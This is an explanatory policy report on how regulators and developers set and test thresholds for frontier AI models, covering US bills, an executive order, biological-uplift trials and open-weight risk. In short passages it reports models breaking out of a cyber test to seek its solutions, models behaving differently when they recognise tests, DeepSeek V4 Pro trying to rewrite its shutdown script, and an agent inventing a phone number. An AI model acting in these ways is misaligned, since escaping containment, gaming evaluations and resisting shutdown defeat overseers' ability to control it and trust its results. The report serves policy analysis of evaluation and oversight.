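The revenue test leaves a gap, because a well-funded laboratory that spent $5 billion on a powerful model but had nothing to sell would be subject only to the first tier's duties. Under the earlier draft it would have had no duties, since a company needed $50 million of revenue to count as a frontier developer.

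The Commerce Department could raise the bill's compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but Trahan's summary mentions no power to lower them. Without that power, small companies would be protected from an ambitious regulator, but Congress would have to pass another law to lower the thresholds if developers learned to build dangerous models with a tenth of the compute.

The bill would also bar states from adding their own rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports. California and New York already use the 10²⁶ threshold, so companies would get a single set of duties while the threshold stayed the same.

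The bill is unlikely to pass before this Congress ends in January. It is waiting in the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, 2026, *US HB9925*). One of its supporters, Suhas Subramanyam, pushed for a committee vote in September and wanted to add rules on containing models during tests, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Senate Republicans blocked attempts in September to fast-track two other AI safety bills, as Lau and colleagues reported.

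### The thresholds companies write for themselves

Under both California's law and the EU's code of practice, compute determines which developers are covered, and those developers must then define their own capability thresholds. By December 2025, twelve companies had already published safety policies, nine of which contained capability thresholds, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

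Each policy describes something a model might do, commits the company to test for it, and lists the safeguards that must be in place if the model can do it. The version of Anthropic's policy that METR examined had one threshold for a model that significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A higher one covered substantial help to a state weapons programme. OpenAI's policy had two levels: "High", which required safeguards to be ready before release, and "Critical", which required them to be ready during development.

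The baseline a capability threshold uses matters as much as the ability it describes. For biological and chemical threats, OpenAI compared the help a model gives novices with the help they could get from tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind used a baseline without generative AI. Both baselines are fixed, so a model that crosses the threshold this year would still cross it in five years, and the threshold could restrict help that everyone already has. Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. Under that test, a model could fall below the threshold because a competitor had released one with the same ability, so the accepted level of danger can rise with each release.

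The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) favours capability thresholds as a compromise, because they are closer to the danger than a count of operations and easier to measure than the probability of a disaster. The Forum represents the developers, who have an interest in thresholds that they write and interpret themselves, but its technical point still holds. The EU's code addresses part of this conflict of interest by requiring the thresholds to be measurable and to include at least one that the model hasn't reached, which makes the developer plan ahead for the next danger.

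Two companies can set their thresholds at different levels, and the more cautious one then has higher costs. California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish but largely lets them decide what those frameworks contain. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department set minimum requirements, which could narrow the differences between companies.

### Executive Order 14409's classified threshold

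The first American capability trigger set by the federal government is in section 3 of Executive Order 14409, from June 2026. The text in the Federal Register sets up this process:

1. Federal agencies develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber abilities and choose the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on meets that definition.
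3. The director of the National Security Agency decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials.
4. The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before sending the model to other trusted partners.
5. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

Every step is voluntary for the developer. Section 3 also states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval for developing or releasing a model. The 30 days end when the first partners get the model, so that period could end well before the public launch.

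The trigger is based only on hacking ability, so it would not cover a model that could help someone design a biological virus but had no unusual cyber skills. The Congressional Research Service sees further gaps if major developers decline to take part, officials define covered models too narrowly, or 30 days is too short to find the risks.

The voluntary design was a political compromise. LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity* cites reports of three camps in the administration. David Sacks favoured fewer limits on the industry, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter controls on models such as Mythos, and the Treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff wanted companies to give early access voluntarily. Trump dropped a version with a 90-day window in May after speaking to Sacks, and signed one with a shorter window two weeks later.

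#### The objections to secrecy

The White House finished the detailed framework by its August deadline but declined to publish it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, according to The Next Web. The companies most likely to be covered therefore had some idea of the rules, which their smaller competitors lacked.

The framework is known only through leaks. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. According to a person familiar with the briefing, neither phrase had a clear definition. Open-weight models appear to be exempt. Companies were told to submit models that were nearly ready to launch and to restrict their own employees' access during the review. The restriction on employee access would be a real advance if it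 holds, because most other rules barely cover how companies use unreleased models internally.

Critics from different camps dislike the arrangement. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger rules, argued in a post on X quoted by Nolan that a rulebook only the companies can read doesn't work. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who wants lighter rules, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Trahan wants a civilian agency in charge. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) also highlights the choice of an intelligence agency over a body such as NIST.

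The government has a fair reason to keep the test questions secret, since developers could train for them and attackers could learn which abilities worry the NSA most. But it could still publish the threshold. De Mooy gives the example of encryption exports, where the US published the key length at which controls began but kept its assessment methods classified. For AI, the government might state publicly that review begins when a model can break into a defended company network from start to finish without help, while keeping the simulated network used for the test secret.

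Semafor offers a less sinister explanation, that officials may not yet have worked out a method worth keeping secret. If so, publishing a draft would let outside experts improve the method and show developers that the threshold might change.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the executive order, the government forced Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline without using a threshold. The Commerce Department's export ban of 12 June covered even foreigners living in the US, Fortune (2026) reported. The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for selected government organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

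More than 30 people from industry and universities signed a letter asking the administration to lift the ban on the model, Kelley (2026) reported in *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model*. They argued that defenders needed the model to repair their networks and that the ban would help foreign competitors.

The decision may have been right, since officials may have had secret evidence of a serious danger and a government needs some way to act quickly. But without a published standard, other developers couldn't tell whether their models would be next, and customers couldn't predict when Anthropic's would return.

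The episode also makes the executive order look less voluntary. Section 3 gives officials no licensing power, but companies have a strong reason to accept a 30-day review because they know the same government can shut down their models by other means.

The FRONTIER Act would replace this kind of improvisation with an emergency power for the commerce secretary to restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill's definition of that risk includes a threshold of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and each would have to state its basis and what the developer must do to end it. The developer could demand a hearing and go to court.

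Those limits would have given Anthropic a written reason for the June shutdown and a list of conditions, but they wouldn't necessarily have shortened it, since it lasted less than 45 days. The bill makes this process the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could still claim to be acting on other grounds, such as ordinary export policy, and courts would probably have to settle that.

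### Using risk or the developer's size instead

The FRONTIER Act's emergency power uses a risk threshold, which combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. Aviation has used such thresholds for decades. Regulators want catastrophic failures to happen less than about once per billion flight hours, and engineers can work towards that figure because they have long records of how parts fail.

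Nobody has comparable records for AI. Suppose a law set the limit at a one-in-1,000 chance per year that a model contributes to a catastrophe. One careful expert might put a model's risk at one in 10,000 and another at one in 100, and the law would allow or block the model depending on which expert the regulator believed. The Frontier Model Forum considers risk thresholds the most direct kind but, for this reason, too difficult to use for now. They make more sense in an emergency, when a specific danger has appeared, than as a routine test for every release.

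A legal threshold can also apply to the company. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose a trigger based on a developer's characteristics, such as spending $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They argue that many risks come from how a company behaves, including how it guards its weights and uses unreleased models. Rules about this conduct fit a company better than a single model, much as banking rules apply to a whole bank rather than to each loan. A company-wide trigger also avoids the problem that reinforcement learning and computing at the time of use pose for compute thresholds, because spending on both appears in the company's accounts.

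Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, says that tying coverage to large investments lets smaller innovators spend their time building technology (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

A threshold based on a developer's spending can miss a small company with a dangerous model. Distillation makes this more likely, since a team with a few million dollars can start from somebody else's model. Spending is also a poor measure for a foreign developer whose accounts an American regulator can't inspect.

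| Trigger | When the answer is known | Cost of finding out | Most likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Before training | Very low | Misses efficient or distilled models |
| Capability | During or after training | Hundreds of thousands of dollars per model, or more | Misses an ability that the testers didn't draw out |
| Risk | After testing and an analysis of likely attackers | High | Depends on whose estimate the regulator accepts |
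| Developer's size | Before training | Very low | Misses small developers |

These triggers work better when each is used for a different duty. Company size is a sensible basis for requiring audits, security and whistleblower protection, because these cost roughly the same however many models a company trains. Officials can use compute to decide which models need testing, as long as they can add a model that seems more capable than expected for its compute. The safeguards a model needs should depend on its capability, although this requires tests good enough to show that it has crossed the threshold.

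Under this combination, a company has to keep track of three tests instead of one, and officials who can designate models case by case can treat a disfavoured company unfairly. The EU limits that danger by listing the factors the Commission should consider and letting the developer ask it to reconsider a designation. An American version would need similar protections, especially after the events of June.

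### Lines that move with the frontier

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. Sexton cites a projection that by 2030, 357 models will have been trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, about twelve times as many as in June 2025, and that 239 will exceed 10²⁶. Testing each of the 357 once, at $500,000 per model, would cost nearly $180 million. Many of them would by then be ordinary products, far less capable than the leading models.

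A relative threshold avoids this growth. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will come within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, with a median of 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028. A regulator could plan its staffing around such a stable number. Hooker also prefers a moving threshold, such as one that covers a fixed percentage of the models released each year.

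Raising the threshold as training runs grow limits the regulator's workload but doesn't make the models below it any safer. If the largest training run grew fourfold each year, a record-setting model would fall below a tenth of the new record after about 20 months, but it could help with an attack as much as before. Relative thresholds suit duties, such as early testing, that are meant for developers whose new models may have unknown abilities. A duty to guard a particular ability should apply to any model that has it, until defences have caught up.

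Developers keep the size of their training runs secret, so a company can't tell whether its own run is within a factor of ten of a competitor's record. A government could collect the figures in confidence and publish a new threshold once a year.

The America First Policy Institute proposes that each developer disclose any system that equals or exceeds the developer's own best result on the executive order's classified benchmark, whatever the system's stage of development. This would cover an unreleased model that staff were already using, which a rule based on release dates would miss. It would also require a developer with weak models to report every small improvement, so the rule would need a minimum capability level.

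### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They suggested using perplexity as the measure, an idea from the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

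Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The tester shows the model a passage one token at a time and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The formula takes a kind of average and turns it upside down:

perplexity = 1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

If the model gave three tokens probabilities of ½, ¼ and ⅛, the product of those probabilities is 1/64, its cube root is ¼, and the perplexity is the reciprocal, 4. The model was about as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

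Perplexity shares some of compute's advantages as a threshold. It takes little computing power to measure, needs no human judges, and improves smoothly as developers add data and computing power, so a company can forecast the result before a large training run. Unlike a count of operations, it also reflects how well a developer uses its compute. DeepSeek-V3's efficient training kept its operation count low, but the benefit of that efficiency would have shown up in its perplexity.

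On 4 December Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work on the idea with others, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

The last objection is the most serious. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model to complete tasks, can make it much better at programming or hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company whose model had reached the perplexity limit could keep making it more capable this way without ever crossing the limit. The limit would then slow progress in text prediction and speed up progress through reinforcement learning, which is harder to monitor.

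A developer could game a perplexity test by submitting a version of its model trained to be slightly less confident in its predictions, which would raise the perplexity but barely affect the model's usefulness. Testers would also need fresh, secret text, because a model trained on that text would predict it too well. Companies divide text into tokens differently, so a fair comparison has to measure prediction per character or per byte.

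Both companies sell frontier models and would be bound by whatever measure they agreed on, so neither is a neutral judge. Outsiders can check most of Kaplan's objections by comparing perplexity with results on hard tasks. The objections rule out perplexity as the only limit, but a regulator could still use it to identify and test models that fall below the compute threshold yet predict new text as well as the models above it.

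## The evidence that a model has crossed a capability threshold

A law can require safeguards for any model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, but someone then has to determine which models could. Testing this directly would mean letting amateurs try to make one, so testers measure something safer and infer from the result how dangerous the model is.

### From a feared harm to a decision

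For a known virus, the reasoning might go through these steps:

1. Threat scenario: an amateur with some scientific training makes and releases the virus.
2. Ability: the model can guide that person past the laboratory problems that usually stop amateurs.
3. Stand-in test: the model answers difficult questions about virology, some of them with images.
4. Elicitation: testers try different prompts, tools and versions of the model to draw out its best performance.
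5. Score: the model gets 58% of the questions right.
6. Safety margin: testers set the alarm well below the score they consider dangerous, because users may later get more out of the model than they did.
7. Judgement: the developer or a regulator decides whether the model needs stronger safeguards.

An error at any step carries through to the decision, and the first error can be leaving out the most likely attacker. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, compares the harm to a gate and an attacker's skills, money and equipment to a ladder to which AI adds rungs. The same AI help might enable a well-equipped laboratory to cause the harm while leaving an amateur far from able to, in which case testers who studied only amateurs would wrongly call the model safe.

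Capability tests can also measure an ability that isn't what holds attackers back. A model that explains uranium enrichment well still can't supply the centrifuges, so better explanations would raise its score without bringing an ordinary user much closer to a bomb.

Even when evaluators have identified the right ability to test, the stand-in test may measure something else. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model from September, describes a test of whether the model can design DNA fragments that get past suppliers' screening and still form a virus. Anthropic acknowledges that the automatic scoring can reject approaches that might work and pass designs that wouldn't, and it plans to drop the test.

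Weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look safe. In another of Anthropic's tests, the model studies measurements of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, and designs new sequences. Fifty-seven skilled people had up to three hours each to take the same test, while the model had up to two hours and a million tokens. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, priced those tokens at $50 and a specialist's time at $150 to $250 an hour. It estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources, so a bigger budget might have raised the model's score.

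It also matters whether testers use a model's average score or its best one. Anthropic's alarm for the RNA test uses the average of eight attempts. Mythos 5.1's average score for predicting how well sequences work beat 90% of the human participants, but its best attempt beat all of them. The average can therefore understate how much the model would help an attacker who could tell which attempt was best.

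A score can also be too high because the model cheated. According to CSIS, OpenAI's models were looking for the solutions to a cyber test when they broke out of it and into Hugging Face in July. Using those solutions would have invalidated their score, but the break-in was better evidence of hacking ability than any score.

Nobody has the data to say how wide the safety margin should be. If it is too narrow, users may find a better method after release that takes the model past the danger level, but a margin that is too wide puts expensive safeguards on harmless models. Anthropic accepted the risk of unnecessary safeguards with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. It had not shown that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons, but it switched on stronger protections because it could no longer confidently rule this out.

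The final judgement about whether a model has crossed a threshold is partly a matter of opinion, and developers usually make it about their own products. Independent funding for evaluators reduces that conflict of interest but can't fix a test that measures the wrong thing.

### Which evidence counts for more

Evidence generally becomes more convincing as the test gets closer to the feared harm, but it also takes longer to collect. The table starts with the weakest kind.

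| Evidence | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Question sets | The model knows the relevant facts | Knowing a fact is different from using it |
| Agent tasks | The model can complete a job in a simulated setting | The simulation leaves out real obstacles |
| Open-ended real-world tests | The model can complete a long, messy job at least once | Few runs, which others can't easily repeat |
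| Controlled uplift trials | How much better people do with the model than without it | Months of work, often on models that are soon out of date |
| Incidents | Somebody used a model to cause or attempt harm | The evidence may come too late, and its absence proves little |

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) explains that automatically marked tests can overstate or understate what a model can do. Scores are inflated when developers train for the test, which is possible because a task precise enough to mark automatically is also precise enough to train for, or when test questions leak into training data. A capable model can also fail because a website requires proof that the user is human, or because the testers gave it a small budget.

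They recommend adding a few long tasks in real settings, with people on hand to clear obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested. Instead of relying on a single score, researchers then read the record of what the model did. In their first trial, an AI agent had to write a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's store. It succeeded, though a person had to step in once when it lost track of where some login details were. It also made up a phone number for Apple's review form. The trial cost $1,000, of which $25 went on developing the app and the rest on repeatedly checking whether Apple had approved it.

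One success may be enough to show that a model has crossed a capability threshold, because a regulator first needs to know whether the model can do the task at all. It can't show how often the model would succeed, and it is a poor basis for ranking models.

Uplift trials are stronger evidence because they measure what people achieve with the model's help, but they still depend on choosing the right task. In one study that CSIS describes, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for producing a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. If 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the group with the model would have. The study didn't test whether participants could carry out their plans.

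Incidents provide the most direct evidence, but it is often incomplete. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who had used Claude in ways that could support weapons development. This suggests people with relevant training may seek such help. It doesn't show that they would have succeeded, or that Claude made success more likely. Anthropic could notice them only because it monitors how people use its models.

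### The laboratory trial of 2025

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do practical laboratory work. The trial, the largest of its kind, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025.

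The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI. They then worked alone towards set goals, without written procedures, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

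Three of the five tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus) together represented the main steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

The AI group did somewhat better on parts of the work. In the cell task, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they finished about six days sooner. A larger share of them also reached 21 of the 22 tracked stages. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show a beginner what healthy cells or good technique look like.

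The result is good evidence against mid-2025 models being able to turn most beginners into competent virologists in two months. It can't rule out a smaller effect, because so few people in either group finished. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The 95% confidence interval for AI's effect runs from cutting the success rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. By a standard formula, a trial would need about 640 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%.

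Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They planned this analysis only after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the main result.

The trial is even weaker evidence about later models. Most sessions used models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and newer biology tools make fewer of the sequence errors that held people back. Users are also learning to get more from AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. On the other hand, they supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and simplified some of the tasks.

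The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own group, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. Funders had no authority over the design. The researchers registered their main measure in advance, so they couldn't choose a more convenient one afterwards.

Such trials are too slow to inform a decision about whether to release a particular model. This one lasted eight weeks, and its results appeared six months later, whereas Executive Order 14409 gives the government up to 30 days with a model. A government could instead repeat the trial every year to measure how quickly the benefit to beginners is growing and to check whether the faster tests predict it.

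### How Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5.2

Developers therefore have to decide with incomplete evidence. Anthropic's current policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, CB-1, again covers significant help to people with basic technical training. A model reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts whom even a well-funded team would need to develop a new kind of weapon. Anthropic already treats its strongest models as having reached CB-1, but in November 2026 it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2.

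The evidence was mixed. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from two exercises in which people had 16 hours to complete a research task with the model's help. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have done it in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Yet no team's report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model also exaggerated how new its ideas were and cited research that was only loosely relevant.

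Anthropic's conclusion is reasonable if CB-2 means replacing an expert's judgement, because a model can save a team weeks of reading and still lead the team to a plan that won't work. Mowshowitz agrees with the conclusion but wants to know how high the numbers would have to go before Anthropic decided otherwise. Without a stated number, outsiders can't predict the decision or check that Anthropic applied the same standard to each model. Mowshowitz also doubts this method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

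The margin had already been narrowing. Anthropic called its decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) records that the company had also updated its threshold for new weapons. Such a change can be sensible as knowledge improves, but it makes results harder to compare across models.

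The September decision on Mythos 5.1 shows how much can depend on a few people. Three chemistry experts rated the model's help. Two considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and the third gave it zero. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agreed that the model probably fell short of CB-2, but noted that Anthropic may have used fewer than ten experts in all. It also found no sign that any outside organisation had checked the biological and chemical findings, although METR had tested the model's AI research ability.

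Anthropic gave Mythos 5 and 5.1 wider biological safeguards than its weaker models without waiting for a clear answer on whether they had reached CB-2. It maintained that neither had, but the safeguards reduced the danger if it was wrong. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes making this a regular practice, with warning levels between the two thresholds for models that remove some of the obstacles to a new weapon. Developers could then add safeguards in stages and rely less on a single yes-or-no decision.

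Anthropic also offers the same model in two forms. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that everyone can use Fable, which has strong biological safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for Mythos. If Anthropic has overestimated the biological danger, the error mainly burdens researchers who have to apply or whose harmless questions the filters block.

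### Tests that models outgrow or recognise

A test is saturated when the best models score so high that the results no longer distinguish between them or show that any of them is safe. Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on virology questions on which human experts averaged 22%. On two longer virology tasks, it scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the warning threshold of 0.80 that Anthropic had set.

Saturated tests can still clear weak models with little effort. A model that does badly on them, after a serious attempt to draw out its ability, probably can't do the harder real task. High scores from the strongest models show only that testers need a harder test, which may not exist. Anthropic no longer runs many of its automated tests of AI research ability because recent models have beaten the best human results. It also classed a test of online influence campaigns as inconclusive, partly because the test appeared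 saturated.

Replacement benchmarks don't last long. Kapoor and colleagues list several popular benchmarks that had successors within two years, and models already score close to the maximum on some of those successors. Testers should therefore start developing the next test while the current one still works. The outside review of Mythos 5.1 found that Anthropic had introduced no new automated test for CB-2 since May.

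The second weakness is that models increasingly show signs of distinguishing tests from real use. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before release. A model that behaves differently when tested may look safer or less capable than it is, and testers can't easily tell by how much. In its August risk report, Anthropic lists as one limit of its analysis that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

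A model that completes a dangerous task in a genuine test can do that task, whether or not it recognised that it was being tested, but a model that fails may still be able to do it. A regulator should therefore ask for more evidence before clearing a model than before examining it more closely, and should compare test results with records of real use where they exist.

### What a test result means

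Even a fairly accurate test can produce more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose that 10% of new models are dangerous, and that a test flags 80% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the harmless ones. For 1,000 models, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The test classifies 890 of the 1,000 models correctly. But only 80 of the 170 flagged models are dangerous, so a flagged model has a 47% chance of being dangerous. The chance for a cleared model is 2.4%, because 20 of the 830 cleared models are dangerous.

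Both figures depend on the share of models that are dangerous, which nobody knows. If it were 1%, a model flagged by the same test would have only a 7% chance of being dangerous, and if it were 30%, a 77% chance. If the share is 10%, as before, and a second, equally accurate and independent test also flags the model, the chance that it is dangerous rises to 88%. A second question set with the same flaw as the first would add much less, because both would tend to be wrong about the same models.

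Whether 47% is enough to act on depends on the costs of the two possible errors. Call the chance of danger p, the cost of leaving a dangerous model unrestricted M, and the cost of restricting a harmless one F. Restricting the model is the better choice when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a missed danger is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff for restricting a model is a 1/11 (about 9%) probability that it is dangerous. The regulator should then restrict flagged models and leave cleared ones alone. If a missed danger is a hundred times as bad, the cutoff falls to about 1%, and even a cleared model needs safeguards, so the test is too weak to affect the decision. If the two errors are equally bad, the cutoff is 50%, and the regulator should leave even a flagged model unrestricted until there is better evidence.

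The same reasoning helps testers choose the score at which to flag a model as dangerous. A lower cutoff catches more dangerous models but also flags more harmless ones. The table compares three illustrative cutoffs for the same 1,000 models. The last column weights the errors, counting each false alarm as 1 and each missed dangerous model as 20.

| Alarm set at | Dangers missed | False alarms | Total cost if a miss costs 2 | If it costs 5 | If it costs 20 |
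|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A low score | 5 | 270 | 280 | 295 | 370 |
| A middling score | 20 | 90 | 130 | 190 | 490 |
| A high score | 50 | 18 | 118 | 268 | 1,018 |

The high setting does the least total harm when a miss is twice as harmful as a false alarm, the middle setting when it is five times as harmful, and the low setting when it is 20 times as harmful. The best setting therefore depends on the danger. The low setting makes sense for biological weapons, where one miss could kill a great many people, even though most of the models it flags would be harmless.

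The harm from a false alarm also depends on the response to it. Withholding a model from everyone does much more harm than blocking a few biological topics for users the developer hasn't checked, so weaker evidence can justify blocking those topics.

### How much proof a rule should need

Bengio and colleagues say lawmakers face an "evidence dilemma". Rules made too early may be ineffective and hard to remove, but if lawmakers wait for conclusive evidence, the harm may already have happened. The companies behind the July open letter wanted protections tied to demonstrated harms, which is close to waiting for conclusive evidence.

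Rishi Bommasani and co-authors argue in *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2025 article in *Science*, that policy should follow evidence and help produce it faster. Under this approach, a lack of evidence is a reason to adopt rules that would produce it. They want governments to encourage testing before release, get companies to disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harm after release and protect outside researchers.

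In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, also from 2025, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warn that high standards of proof can become a reason to delay regulation. The tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry around 1990 both tried to delay regulation by calling for more evidence. AI companies also hold much of the relevant information, so a government that waits for proof may need facts that only those companies can supply. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell therefore want the first rules to help people identify and study the risks.

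So the two papers recommend similar first steps. The harder disagreement is about what to do while the evidence is still coming in, and it helps to compare the harm from a false alarm with the harm from a missed danger. A government that demands 95% certainty before acting treats a false alarm as 19 times as bad as a missed danger. That could be right for a permanent ban on a useful product, but it makes little sense for a duty to report test results, which is a small burden on a developer if the model proves harmless.

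But the same formula can justify almost any restriction on the slightest suspicion if people are free to imagine how much harm a missed threshold would do. A regulator should therefore have to explain how the harm would come about, which step the model makes easier, and why the proposed restriction would prevent it. Weak evidence could then support light duties such as disclosure and incident reports, while delaying a release would require stronger evidence.

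Lawmakers can write duties that nobody is yet able to carry out. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a study for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) reviews each clause of OpenAI's June proposal for a federal law, which would require tests for severe risks before release, comparable public reports and yearly outside audits. Khan points out that these duties depend on test methods, measures and qualified assessors that don't yet exist. For example, there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or how much AI is speeding up its own development. The proposal also doesn't define "severe risk".

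Definitions can take years to settle. Khan notes that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, officials still hadn't decided which incidents companies must report. Public reports on safety practices could start much sooner, because California's law and the EU's code already provide templates for them.

The order matters because OpenAI's proposal would also override state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that if Congress overrode those laws first, working state rules would disappear before the federal ones could function. The FRONTIER Act, which would also displace state rules, could create a similar gap. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement has a published test method and enough people qualified to apply it.

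## Applying capability thresholds to open-weight models

Even with a reliable test, a regulator has to decide which version of a model to judge. In November 2026 Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, published tests of DeepSeek's V4 Pro. The model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 12% of runs with the provider's filters on and in 40% without them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). If a rule set the limit at 25%, DeepSeek's hosted service would pass and the downloadable weights of the same model would fail. DeepSeek commissioned the tests, but it agreed the fee in advance and did not review or change the findings, according to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026).

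A regulator can reasonably judge a closed model together with its filters and account checks, but has to judge an open-weight model by the most a capable person could get it to do after removing its refusals and training it further.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI applied the same threshold to a closed system and to open-weight models. In July, it treated the closed system, ChatGPT agent, as having reached its "High" level for biology, and launched it with extra filters and monitoring. In August, before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models, it checked that they would stay below "High" even after its own experts had tried to make them dangerous. If they had reached "High", OpenAI probably would not have released them.

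### The case for a lower threshold

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that an open-weight model should trigger duties at a lower measured capability than a closed one. They work for Concordia AI and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), the company that publishes the GLM models. Some of the burden of the proposal would fall on Z.AI itself, which makes the argument more credible.

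They give three reasons why the same score is more worrying in an open model:

- The score of the released model understates what a skilled team could reach by fine-tuning it.
- Everyone gets the weights at once. An ordinary user doesn't need the skill to strip out the safeguards, because a professional team can do it and post the altered copy.
- Nobody can monitor how people use the copies, so misuse can continue unnoticed.

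Society's ability to withstand an attack offsets some of the risk of publishing a model. A model might be too dangerous to publish before hospitals have repaired their networks but acceptable afterwards.

Suppose a model is dangerous once it succeeds at some task 60% of the time, and a good team can add 12 percentage points by fine-tuning it. That team could raise a model that scores 50% at release to 62%. A regulator who has only the release score should therefore act at 48%.

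Testers should not count that gain twice. If they have already fine-tuned the model and measured 62%, they should compare that with the original 60%, not the lowered figure. Some extra margin is still reasonable, because attackers will have years to find better methods and nobody can withdraw the model. A missed danger also does more harm when the model can't be withdrawn, so weaker evidence justifies acting.

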